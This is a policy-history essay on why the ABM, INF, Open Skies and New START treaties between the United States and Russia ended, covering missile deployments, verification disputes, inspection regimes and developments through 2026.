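Powell's account of a declining state does not fit the American withdrawal, since American power was growing relative to Russia's. Similar reasoning may apply to the smaller states, however. American officials feared that North Korea or Iraq could deter the United States from intervening near their borders once they could hit an American city. Kissinger had worried in 1969 that Soviet missiles would weaken a president's resolve in the same way.

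Domestic politics decided how the limit on missile defence ended. Both parties in Congress had voted for a national missile defence, but Clinton tried to amend the treaty to allow it, while Bush preferred no treaty. Maurer's account of the 1972 negotiations suggests that some Republican officials had always seen the limits as a temporary convenience.

### Moscow's first response

On the day of the notice, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the decision a mistake and said Russia had refused repeated American proposals to leave the treaty together (*Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, 2001). But he also said "with full certainty" that the exit did not threaten Russia's security, because Russian missiles could penetrate defences. The White House welcomed the statement in its *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001).

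Putin had few other options. Russia's economy had shrunk badly in the 1990s, and he wanted Western investment. He also asked for an agreement to cut each side's arsenal to a verifiable limit of 1,500 to 2,200 warheads, because Russia could no longer afford to match a larger American arsenal.

He got a treaty, but a weak one. On 24 May 2002, before the American withdrawal took effect, the two presidents signed the Moscow Treaty, which committed each country to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by the end of 2012, the range Bush had already announced for American forces. The treaty had no inspections of its own, did not require either side to destroy the warheads it removed, and let either side leave on three months' notice. Edelman nonetheless credits it with the largest numerical reductions of any nuclear arms treaty, and takes its quick negotiation as a sign that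 goodwill had survived the end of the ABM Treaty.

Russia abandoned START II on 14 June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty. The two countries had signed START II in 1993 to ban land-based missiles with multiple warheads, which can each attack several targets and so reward striking first. The US Senate and the Russian parliament both approved it, but the Russian parliament did so on the condition that the United States also approve 1997 agreements about the ABM Treaty. The Senate never voted on those agreements, so START II never took effect.

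Losing START II was still a drawback of the withdrawal. Under START II, Russia would have given up its heaviest missiles, which were the cheapest way to overwhelm a defence. Without START II, Russia could keep them and even build new ones. How much the United States lost is uncertain, since START II was already stalled and Russia might never have been willing to pay for the single-warhead missiles it would have needed instead.

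### The weapons of 2018

Relations deteriorated from about 2003. Edelman attributes this mainly to the Iraq War, the popular uprisings in Georgia and Ukraine (which Putin blamed on the United States), and NATO's promise of future membership to both countries. Missile defence also became part of the dispute. In 2007 the Bush administration proposed putting ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic, which the ABM Treaty's ban on foreign sites would have prevented. President Obama cancelled that plan in 2009 in favour of shorter-range interceptors, but Russia objected to those too.

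On 1 March 2018 Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons and presented them as an answer to the American withdrawal. They included Sarmat, a heavy missile that can attack over the South Pole; Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres at very high speed towards its target; Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile; and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. The historian David Kaiser, writing in Time that year, cited Putin's explanation in arguing that the United States had wrecked late twentieth-century arms control, much as Germany and Japan had wrecked that of the 1930s.

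Russia might well have built much of this anyway. Sarmat replaces an ageing Soviet missile that was made in Ukraine. Soviet engineers were already working on gliders like Avangard in the 1980s, when the ABM Treaty was in force. A few dozen American interceptors could not have stopped the missiles Russia already had, as Putin said in 2001. Russia was also invading its neighbours and spending heavily on its armed forces, so it had other reasons to display frightening weapons.

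But Burevestnik and Poseidon make little military sense except as ways around a missile defence. The Soviet work on gliders also partly supports the critics, because it was a response to Reagan's plans for space-based defences. Without a treaty, Russian planners had to prepare for whatever the United States might build over the following decades. Most likely, Russia would have modernised its forces anyway, and the American exit affected which weapons it chose and gave Putin a convenient justification.

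### What the United States has built

The United States installed the first interceptors in silos at Fort Greely in 2004. Since 2017 the system has had 44, with 40 in Alaska and 4 in California. By the end of 2023 they had hit their targets in 12 of 21 tests, under conditions that the testers largely planned in advance. In 2020 a smaller ship-based interceptor also destroyed a target that imitated a long-range missile.

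Two decades after leaving the treaty, the United States had 44 long-range interceptors, fewer than half the number the treaty had allowed it at one site. But it could now use them to defend the whole country, base other interceptors on ships, and connect radars and satellites that the treaty would have restricted. If four interceptors are fired at each incoming missile, 44 are enough for eleven missiles, which might matter against North Korea but not against Russia.

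In a January 2025 executive order, President Trump called for a far broader defense, a shield against missile attacks by any country, including Russia and China. The project is now called Golden Dome. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), project director General Michael Guetlein said in September 2026 that the first stage, due in 2028, would connect existing systems to stop small states' missiles and surprise attacks on American leaders. A second stage with newer technology is due in 2035. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are to begin in 2027.

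Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system matching the executive order would cost about $1.2 trillion over twenty years, with space-based interceptors making up 60 per cent of the total. The two figures may describe different systems, since the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on its design. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, the CBO's version would need 7,800 satellites to stop about ten long-range missiles launched at nearly the same time. It would need so many because most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. A full Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm the system.

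Guetlein told Congress in April that he would drop the space-based interceptors if they proved unaffordable, according to DefenseScoop's *CBO estimates Golden Dome-like missile shield could cost $1.2T over 2 decades* (2026). Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but the Pentagon asked for most of its 2027 funds through a special budget bill that may never pass. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that in November Senate appropriators instead proposed about $9.8 billion in ordinary funding and demanded an independent cost estimate. The programme's deputy director says the 2028 goal is still on track.

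### Did the United States need to leave?

Supporters of the withdrawal make a strong point that the treaty regulated a contest between two countries, while the missiles that worried Congress belonged to others. Russia did not respond to the withdrawal with a build-up, and the two governments agreed on deep nuclear cuts within months. North Korea has since acquired the kind of missiles that the 1999 law was meant to defend against. Even an unreliable defence may make it easier for a president to stand by South Korea in a crisis, and it could save a city if deterrence failed.

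Critics at the time feared a new arms race, including one in space, as the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty Threatens US and International Security* warned. The race did not come quickly, and it had several causes when it did. The critics had a better argument for amending the treaty instead. An amendment allowing 100 interceptors for national defence would have covered every long-range interceptor the United States has since put in silos, and would have kept a legal limit that Russia valued. Clinton had failed to get such an amendment, but in late 2001 Russia was apparently ready to permit more testing. The Bush administration had little interest in a compromise that preserved the treaty.

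In June 2002, Bush described the task ahead as defence against "limited missile attacks" (Bush 2002, *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*). No treaty held his successors to that aim, and in 2025 one of them abandoned it. Russian officials had refused a small amendment to the 1972 treaty in the 1990s because they feared what might follow. They were right that the United States might try to build a larger defence, but they misjudged how soon it would do so.

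## Why did the treaty on intermediate-range missiles end?

The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019, accusing Russia of building and deploying a forbidden missile. The accusation was almost certainly true. The United States had made no such accusation when it left the ABM Treaty. Some American officials had also wanted to leave the INF Treaty because China, which had never joined, had built much of its missile force in the banned ranges. Russia had made a similar complaint about its own neighbours' missiles more than a decade earlier.

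### What the treaty removed

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a missile with three warheads and a range of about 4,000 kilometres. It could hit most NATO countries but not the United States, and some European leaders doubted that an American president would "trade New York for Bonn". In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in five European countries and to offer the Soviet Union talks. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that the allies did not expect the Soviets to bargain away the SS-20 unless they faced a similar threat. Soviet negotiators walked out when the first American missiles arrived in 1983. They returned in 1985, and two years later Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the total ban that President Reagan had proposed in 1981.

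The treaty banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Ballistic missiles coast to their targets along an arc, while cruise missiles fly like small aircraft. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). Henry Kissinger pointed out to the Senate that longer-range Soviet missiles and aircraft could still attack the SS-20's targets.

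Inspectors began by checking all 31 sites declared by the United States and all 133 declared by the Soviet Union. After that, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year, a limit that later fell to 15 and then 10. Up to 30 American inspectors also permanently monitored a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets did the same at Magna, Utah. Over thirteen years, the Americans carried out 851 inspections and the other side 540.

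The inspections ended on schedule on 31 May 2001, but the ban had no end date. From then on, each side relied on satellites and other intelligence to check compliance. Longer inspections might not have caught the later violation, because inspectors could visit only the sites named in the treaty. They kept a permanent watch only at plants that assembled ballistic missiles, and the missile in dispute was a cruise missile.

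### How Russia tested the 9M729

The treaty did not limit missiles for ships and aircraft, so it let each side test them on land from a fixed launcher used only for tests. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a US statement from November 2018, Russia used this exception while secretly developing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, which it probably began by the mid-2000s. Coats said Russia first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, which would have been legal for a naval missile. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres, which would have been legal for a short-range one.

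Neither kind of test looked like a violation by itself, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly prohibited distances from the back of a truck. The Diplomat's *Revealed US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) adds that once Russia had tested the 9M729 to the longer range, putting it on a mobile ground launcher immediately broke the treaty.

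The tests began in 2008, but the United States did not raise them with Russia until May 2013 and made its accusation public only in July 2014. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official responsible for arms control, told Congress that analysts had seen a cruise missile but needed years to establish that Russia was launching it from the ground. Some senators suspected that the Obama administration had kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate was considering in 2010. Gottemoeller's explanation accounts well for the delay up to 2011, but not for the next year and a half, because the administration was already briefing Congress about the violation in late 2011.

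*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that the United States probably discovered the violation before it gave Russia a substantial advantage. Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet intermediate-range force before the treaty. James Mattis, the defence secretary, said in 2017 that the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage". The United States therefore had a long time to respond, but its protests did not stop the deployment. Russia moved the first missiles from the test site to another base in December 2016, more than two years after the United States publicly accused it of the violation.

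### Denials and counter-accusations

Russia at first denied everything and demanded more evidence, which Coats believed was an attempt to learn how the United States had found out. American officials gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, but published little. After they named the missile in November 2017, Russia admitted that the 9M729 existed but said it had never flown as far as 480 kilometres. That claim became harder to believe in October 2025, when Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia was firing the missile at Ukraine and other Ukrainian officials said one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

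Russia made three accusations of its own. It said that target missiles used in American missile-defence tests were banned weapons, that armed drones counted as cruise missiles, and that an American missile-defence site in Romania could launch cruise missiles. The United States rejected all three. The complaint about Romania was the most serious, because the site uses the Mark 41, a launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from American ships. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States launched a Tomahawk from a Mark 41 on land. The Pentagon said this launcher was set up differently from the one in Romania. The test did not prove that the United States had violated the treaty, but Russia had some reason to worry.

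The treaty's commission for settling such disputes met in November 2016 and December 2017 without result. In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that its range was legal, if the Americans would show that the Romanian launchers could not fire cruise missiles. The American delegation insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment.

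The United States had a good technical reason to refuse Russia's offer. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it could fly before running out of fuel, and no one can determine that distance by looking at a missile on display. An exchange of visits might still have settled the complaint about Romania. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*, neither government made a serious effort to save the treaty after President Trump said in October 2018 that he would end it.

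The United States used two legal routes at once, suspension for material breach and formal withdrawal. In December 2018 Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, declared Russia in material breach and said the United States would suspend its obligations in 60 days unless Russia complied. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended them and gave the six months' notice required for withdrawal. Russia suspended its obligations the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

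### The missiles of countries outside the treaty

American officials gave very different estimates of how much of China's missile force the treaty would have banned. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, said at a Moscow press conference that it would have banned between a third and a half of China's ballistic missiles (Interfax, *Meeting between Putin, Trump in Paris in November to take place*, 2018). Mark Esper, the defence secretary, said in August 2019 that it would have banned more than 80 per cent of China's inventory. They may have counted different things, since Bolton spoke only of ballistic missiles. China had more than 1,250 ground-launched missiles in the banned ranges, according to a 2020 Pentagon report cited in Edelman's CSBA paper. The United States then had one type of conventional ground-launched ballistic missile, with a range of at most 300 kilometres, and no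 ground-launched cruise missiles.

Russia had complained about its neighbours' missiles first. In 2005 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, protested about the treaty so strongly that his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, joked that the United States would follow Russia out. In 2007 Ivanov told Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted intermediate-range missiles in its south and east "to counter Iran, Pakistan, and China", not in the west. Gates refused to support ending the treaty. Vladimir Putin publicly attacked the treaty that year at a security conference in Munich, and by 2014 a Russian deputy defence minister was saying that almost 30 countries had such missiles, most of them near Russia.

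The obvious remedy was to bring those countries into the treaty. Bolton said American officials had considered this as early as 2004, and that the efforts "all failed". In 2007 Russia proposed at the United Nations that every country with such missiles join the ban. The United States supported the idea in a joint statement, but no other country joined.

The United States and Russia had little to offer other countries in return for joining the treaty. In 1987 the Soviet Union gave up the SS-20 to get rid of American missiles that could reach its cities from West Germany. Twenty years later neither the United States nor Russia had any such missiles to trade. China would have had to destroy weapons that could hit American bases in Japan and Guam, while the United States kept its cruise missiles on ships and aircraft. Staying outside the treaty suited China much better, and in October 2018 it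 urged the United States not to leave, a position Bolton said he would probably share if he lived in Beijing.

### How much did each cause contribute?

On the day the treaty ended, Esper called the American withdrawal "a direct result" of Russia's violations (*Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty*, 2019). Pompeo said Russia was "solely responsible" (DW, *Russia and the US nuke 32-year-old INF treaty*, 2019), and NATO agreed (*Statement by the North Atlantic Council on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 2019). Shortly afterwards, Esper told reporters that the treaty's end left the United States free to put new missiles in Asia and that he wanted them there "sooner rather than later" (SpaceWar).

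Others had been more open about China. When Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty, he blamed both Russia and China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty*. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, had told the Senate in 2017 that the treaty's limits made it harder to keep up with China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*.

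The Arms Control Association's *Trump's Counterproductive Decision to "Terminate" the INF Treaty* notes that Bolton called for leaving the treaty over China in 2011, years before the United States publicly accused Russia of violating it. He later said in Moscow that the Russian violation was "a major factor" in the decision to leave. When a reporter asked whether the United States would still leave if Russia complied, Bolton did not answer directly, saying only that it was hard to make Russia return to obligations it denied breaking.

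But the rise of China does not explain the timing. In December 2017 the Trump administration was still calling the treaty a pillar of international stability. It began research on a new missile and imposed sanctions on companies that helped build the 9M729, but promised to end both if Russia complied. Ten months later Trump reversed this policy. The balance of missiles in Asia cannot have changed much in that time, but Bolton had joined the administration.

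Russia's violation probably mattered more than China's intermediate-range missiles, because it made withdrawal acceptable to people who did not want to leave. European allies had little interest in a missile race in Asia, and they would have been much less likely to support withdrawal if Russia had been obeying the treaty. But China's missiles gave the United States something to gain from leaving besides punishing Russia. Without those missiles, the United States might have stayed in the treaty for years and kept to its December 2017 policy of answering the violation with talks, sanctions and research on a missile of its own.

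Russia's reasons are harder to establish. American officials treated its early complaints about the treaty as evidence of motive. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*, a State Department compliance report listed Russia's earlier overtures against the treaty as "important context" for the violation. Coats thought Russia had designed its new precision missiles mainly to threaten military and economic targets in Europe, although Russia's neighbours did have intermediate-range missiles and the 9M729 could reach parts of Asia. Russian leaders had also threatened to aim intermediate-range missiles at American missile-defence sites in Poland, the Czech Republic and Romania.

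Fear of China, Iran or Pakistan also doesn't explain the secrecy. Russia could have left the treaty lawfully on six months' notice, as the United States had left the ABM Treaty. But that would have freed the United States to put missiles back in Europe, within minutes of Russian bases. By cheating, Russia could have its own missiles while the treaty still bound the United States. Coats believed this was Russia's aim.

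### What the two sides deployed afterwards

The United States had no replacement missile ready. In August 2019 rdnewsnow reported Pentagon estimates that a cruise missile could be ready for deployment in 18 months and a ballistic missile in five years or more. The army did not send Typhon, a truck-mounted launcher that can fire Tomahawk missiles, to the northern Philippines until April 2024. It went for an exercise, but the army left it there afterwards despite China's protests.

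Both sides at first claimed to be showing restraint in Europe. NATO's defence ministers said in 2019 that the alliance had no intention of putting new land-based nuclear missiles there, and two years later its leaders were preparing to repeat this (Gould, 2021, *NATO members set to say they won't deploy land-based nukes in Europe*). Putin declared a moratorium under which Russia would not deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO did not take the offer seriously, because Russia had already deployed the 9M729 missile. The Arms Control Association's *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis* reports that by 2019 American intelligence agencies counted four battalions of it, including one for testing.

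In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 its foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia. The moratorium was Russia's own promise, made without any inspections, and Russia could withdraw it at will. The treaty had ended six years earlier, although *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the announcement as Russia saying it would stop abiding by the treaty.

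Russia has since moved Oreshnik missiles to Belarus, the last event covered in *How the INF Treaty died*, Arms Control Wonk's collection of posts on the treaty. *The Bear With The Bomb* (Loss and Westgaard, 2026) reports that Russia also moved some nuclear warheads there in May 2026.

European governments are now buying and building long-range conventional missiles. Germany agreed to buy Tomahawks from the United States at a NATO summit in Ankara in July 2026 (Bulleri, *Deutschland kauft Tomahawk-Marschflugkörper in den USA*, 2026). NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the German plan to acquire American intermediate-range weapons "excellent news" (Rhein-Zeitung, *US-Raketen für Deutschland*, 2026). Aviation Week's *Europe Races to Close Deep-Strike Gaps* lists cruise missiles, hypersonic weapons and one-way attack drones among the options.

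Most of Europe's new missiles are due from 2027, according to YAC News' *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report from November. In the meantime, Russia has the larger ground-launched missile force in Europe, and China has by far the largest in Asia.

Powers outside the treaty seem to have mattered more to the United States than to Russia. The United States sent its first new launcher to Asia, while Russia has used its new missiles against Ukraine and placed them next to NATO territory.

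### Would staying in have held Russia back?

Leaving the treaty did not remove the Russian missiles, as Kimball (2019) objected for the Arms Control Association in *Statement from Daryl G. Kimball, executive director* on the day the treaty ended. He also warned of unconstrained competition with no agreement to replace the treaty. *Trump Trashes Another Treaty*, a 2018 opinion article from the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that leaving put the United States in a worse position than staying, even taking China into account. Until the treaty ended in August 2019, Russia had to deny what the 9M729 could do, which made it awkward to test the missile openly or build it in large numbers.

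However, the treaty might not have stopped Oreshnik. The Pentagon said Russia had based the missile on the RS-26, a ballistic missile that Russia tested before the treaty ended. In May 2012 an RS-26 flew about 5,800 kilometres, just beyond the banned range. Its next two tests covered only 2,050 kilometres.

The treaty's chief American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, told the Senate in 1988 that a single test beyond 5,500 kilometres would make a missile long-range and so exempt from the ban. The State Department then narrowed this reading, saying the ban might still apply if the missile had flown that far only because it carried a lighter load, such as one warhead instead of several. The department did not say whether the Soviet Union agreed. Russia could therefore have argued that Oreshnik was legal under the INF Treaty, though the missile would then have counted towards Russia's New START limits.

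If the United States had stayed in the INF Treaty, it might have slowed the growth of Russia's 9M729 missile force for about three years. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 would probably have ended any remaining restraint. Within a year of the invasion, Russia suspended New START, which it had been keen to extend in 2021. It would hardly have been more careful with the INF Treaty, which it had been violating since before 2014.

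Staying in the treaty longer would have brought the United States a modest benefit, and it would have given up little by doing so. In 2019 it had no missile to deploy, and no ally had offered to host one. The treaty allowed research but banned flight tests, so the United States would eventually have had to leave to field a weapon like Typhon. It could have put off leaving while it developed the launcher and looked for a host, which would have kept Russia under at least a formal obligation.

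## Why did the Open Skies and New START treaties end?

When the INF Treaty ended in August 2019, the United States and Russia still had two treaties that allowed them to inspect each other's forces. The Open Skies Treaty let them photograph each other's territory from the air, and New START let them count each other's long-range nuclear warheads. The United States left Open Skies in November 2020, and Russia followed in December 2021. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

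### How an Open Skies flight worked

President Eisenhower proposed mutual observation flights in 1955, and the Soviet Union refused because it thought he wanted to spy. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989. Under the Open Skies Treaty that followed, each member had to accept a fixed number of flights a year, based roughly on the size of its territory. The United States had to accept 42, Russia and Belarus together 42, and Portugal two. A member could make as many flights as it had to accept, but could not use more than half of another member's quota.

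The Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* describes how observation flights worked. The visiting country gave at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival. The host had 24 hours to reply and could require the visitors to use a host aircraft. The visitors handed over a flight plan at least 24 hours before take-off. The host could ask for changes for safety or practical reasons but could not declare any place off limits. The visitors normally had to finish within 96 hours of arriving.

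The cameras could show no detail finer than 30 centimetres, which was enough to identify artillery, fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles. Cameras capture finer detail from lower down, so experts from the member states tested each aircraft and set a minimum height for using its cameras. Covers kept crews from taking pictures on the way into the host country, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Treaty on Open Skies* (2020). Officers from the host country also flew on the aircraft. The host received a copy of every image, and any other member could buy one.

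Open Skies members made more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2019. According to *Saving the Open Skies Treaty* (Graef, 2020), almost a third went over Russia and Belarus, partly because NATO countries had agreed not to fly over one another. The United States flew over Russia nearly 200 times, and Russia flew over the United States about 70 times.

### Kaliningrad and the Georgian border

Mike Pompeo announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty because Russia was breaking it. One dispute concerned Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 Russia limited observation flights there to 500 kilometres each, saying that a Polish aircraft had zigzagged over the region and disrupted its only international airport. Russia argued that a single 500-kilometre flight could still photograph at least 77 per cent of the region,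 and that the United States had set a distance limit for Alaska. The other members thought the Kaliningrad limit broke the treaty.

The second dispute began with Russia's war against Georgia in 2008, after which Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. Observation flights had to stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any country outside the treaty. From 2010 Russia applied this rule to its borders with the two regions, and no other member agreed. Georgia banned Russian flights in response. Members had to approve each year's flights by consensus, and because of this dispute they made no regular flights in 2018.

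Russia calculated that the closed strip covered 0.02 per cent of its territory. The strip probably had little military value, but a country that respected the closure would in effect have been treating the two regions as states.

Russia also stopped an American–Canadian flight over a large military exercise in September 2019, citing air safety. The United States had imposed its own restrictions in 2017, including a limit on flights over Hawaii. Davis notes in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that in its public reports from 2005 to 2017, the State Department expressed concern about Russia's conduct but did not call it a violation. The department did call it a violation in the 2018 report, the first written entirely under President Trump.

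American allies shared the complaints about Russia but opposed withdrawal. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty* reports that Germany, France, Poland and Britain had told Washington that Russia's violations did not justify leaving. Pompeo said the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. When reporters asked Christopher Ford, a senior State Department official, what Russia would have to do, he gave no specific answer.

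The main disputes were already six and ten years old in 2020, so they do not explain why the United States left Open Skies that year. The administration also ignored a law that required it to tell Congress 120 days before giving notice. Giving notice in May ensured that the United States would be out before the next presidential term began, whoever won the November election.

### What satellites could not replace

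The United States could leave the Open Skies Treaty without losing much information because it had better sources than the treaty's observation flights. Even commercial satellites could show details as small as 25 centimetres, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. *Open Skies*, a paper from the European think tank ECFR, argued that neither the United States nor Russia would lose much if the treaty ended, because both had high-resolution satellites, and that Europe would lose most.

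But the United States already had excellent spy satellites when it signed the treaty in 1992, and it wanted the flights for other reasons. The Carnegie Endowment's *Is There a Future for Open Skies Without Russia?* (2021) describes the American aims as openness in principle and leadership within NATO, while Russia, with weaker satellites, cared more about the images.

This difference led to a complaint about relative gains. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020), some American military and intelligence officials warned that better cameras might help Russia make up for its weaker satellites. Russia answered that the 30-centimetre limit applied to digital cameras as well as film. Pompeo also said that Russia appeared to be using the images to plan strikes on critical infrastructure, though Ford conceded that this would not violate the treaty.

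Cost also played a part. The two American observation aircraft were old, and Congress had provided $41.5 million towards replacing them. Senator Tom Cotton, a longtime critic of the treaty, was pleased that the United States would no longer have to pay.

Better satellites made it easier for the United States to leave the Open Skies Treaty, but an administration that cared less about what allies thought made the decision. Unlike the ABM Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty did not stop the United States from building anything.

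Most of the allies had no observation satellites. Satellites also follow fixed orbits, while an Open Skies team could choose its route, and ordinary satellite cameras cannot see through cloud. Governments usually keep satellite images secret to protect their methods, but treaty members could discuss Open Skies photographs openly. This avoided the problem of secret sources that Britain raised in 1933 over German rearmament. The Finnish institute FIIA's *Turbulence in arms control* counts 22 Open Skies flights over Russia during the first phase of the war in Ukraine.

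Open Skies flights did not always settle arguments. The Russian Foreign Ministry claims that 19 flights in the summer of 2014 proved there was no Russian military build-up on the Ukrainian border, but NATO governments said at the time that there was one.

The American exit also reduced what the remaining members could see. Graef counts 57 flights by European countries and Canada aboard the American aircraft, which could fly more than 6,000 kilometres. The Swedish and Romanian aircraft had a range of less than 3,000 kilometres, too short for much of Siberia. The Pentagon offered to look into giving allies more images, but the allies would depend on what the United States chose to share.

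### Why Russia followed

Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but American allies could still fly over Russia, and Russia feared they would pass their photographs to Washington. In late December 2020 it demanded that every remaining member promise in writing, by 1 January, not to do so. Sixteen foreign ministers refused in a joint letter, and on 15 January Russia announced it would start to leave. In May 2021 the Biden administration said the United States would not rejoin, and Russia completed its exit that December.

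The Carnegie Endowment's article doubts that security was Russia's main worry, since the photographs would have added little to what American satellites already showed. It argues that Russia wanted equal status with the United States, and blames the Europeans for waiting instead of taking the warning seriously. The article seems right that the photographs would have added little. But Russia had hosted more flights than any other member, and after the American exit it could no longer fly over the United States, the country it most wanted to observe in return. Russia could still photograph American bases in Europe, but apparently this was not enough to keep it in the treaty.

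Thirty-two countries remain in the Open Skies Treaty, and Belarus is still formally one of them. The members can still fly over one another, but they can no longer fly over Russia, the country most of them joined to observe.

### What New START limited and how inspectors checked it

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, so the actual number of warheads could be somewhat higher.

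Satellite images show silos, submarines and bombers, but not how many warheads a missile carries under its nose cone. New START therefore gave each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts had covered to hide their design. This comes close to Coe and Vaynman's ideal of an inspection that reveals cheating and little else.

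Checking one missile at a time can still catch a large violation. Suppose a country has secretly added warheads to one missile in ten. Ten random checks have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one such missile, and twenty checks about 88 per cent. The two countries also exchanged full lists of their weapons twice a year and told each other when they moved any, so an inspector could compare what was at a base with what should have been there.

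### How the inspections stopped

The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before they agreed to pause them in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They extended the treaty in February 2021, days before it was due to expire, but did not restart the inspections. In August 2022 the United States tried to resume them. Russia refused, saying that Western sanctions and airspace closures kept its own inspectors from travelling to the United States.

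On 21 February 2023, a year into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said the West wanted to defeat Russia and was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases, so it was absurd to let Americans inspect them. He also complained that the treaty left out the British and French arsenals. Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits until 2026, but it stopped sending data. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in return.

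Russia probably used New START to put pressure on the United States over Ukraine. The nuclear balance between the two countries had hardly changed, and in September 2022 Russia still declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests another explanation, because it predicts that a state at war will refuse inspections that might help its enemy. Ukrainian drones did strike one of Russia's bomber bases, Engels, in December 2022. But this explanation is less likely, because Russia had blocked inspections four months before those attacks and gave a different reason.

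### Putin's offer and the expiry

New START had to end in February 2026 because its only extension had been used. The United States and Russia could have replaced it, but each refused to negotiate at a different time. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed talks on a successor, but Russia refused to discuss nuclear arms while the United States was arming Ukraine.

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep New START's limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Lewis and Stein point out in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) that the offer covered only the numerical limits, not the treaty's definitions or inspections. In the Arms Control Today editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association says Trump turned the offer down and did not try to negotiate a successor treaty.

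New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein cite an Axios report that American and Russian envoys in Abu Dhabi had reached an informal understanding to stay within its limits for six months while they began to discuss a new treaty. This seems to have achieved little. When the six months ended, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that Washington had refused a dialogue under current conditions.

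Since then, Russia has presented itself as the willing party. In September its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November a Russian-led military alliance regretted that nobody had taken up the offer to preserve the limits (Sputnik, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026). Russia did make the last concrete offer, but it had ended the exchange of data that would have made the offer easier to trust.

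### The argument about China

Marshall Billingslea, Trump's arms control envoy in 2020, called the absence of China "one main failing" of New START. At the time, the Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. The Pentagon has forecast that China will have over 1,000 by 2030. The US and Russian totals include weapons in storage and some awaiting dismantlement. China's arsenal looks less small when compared with the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed each country.

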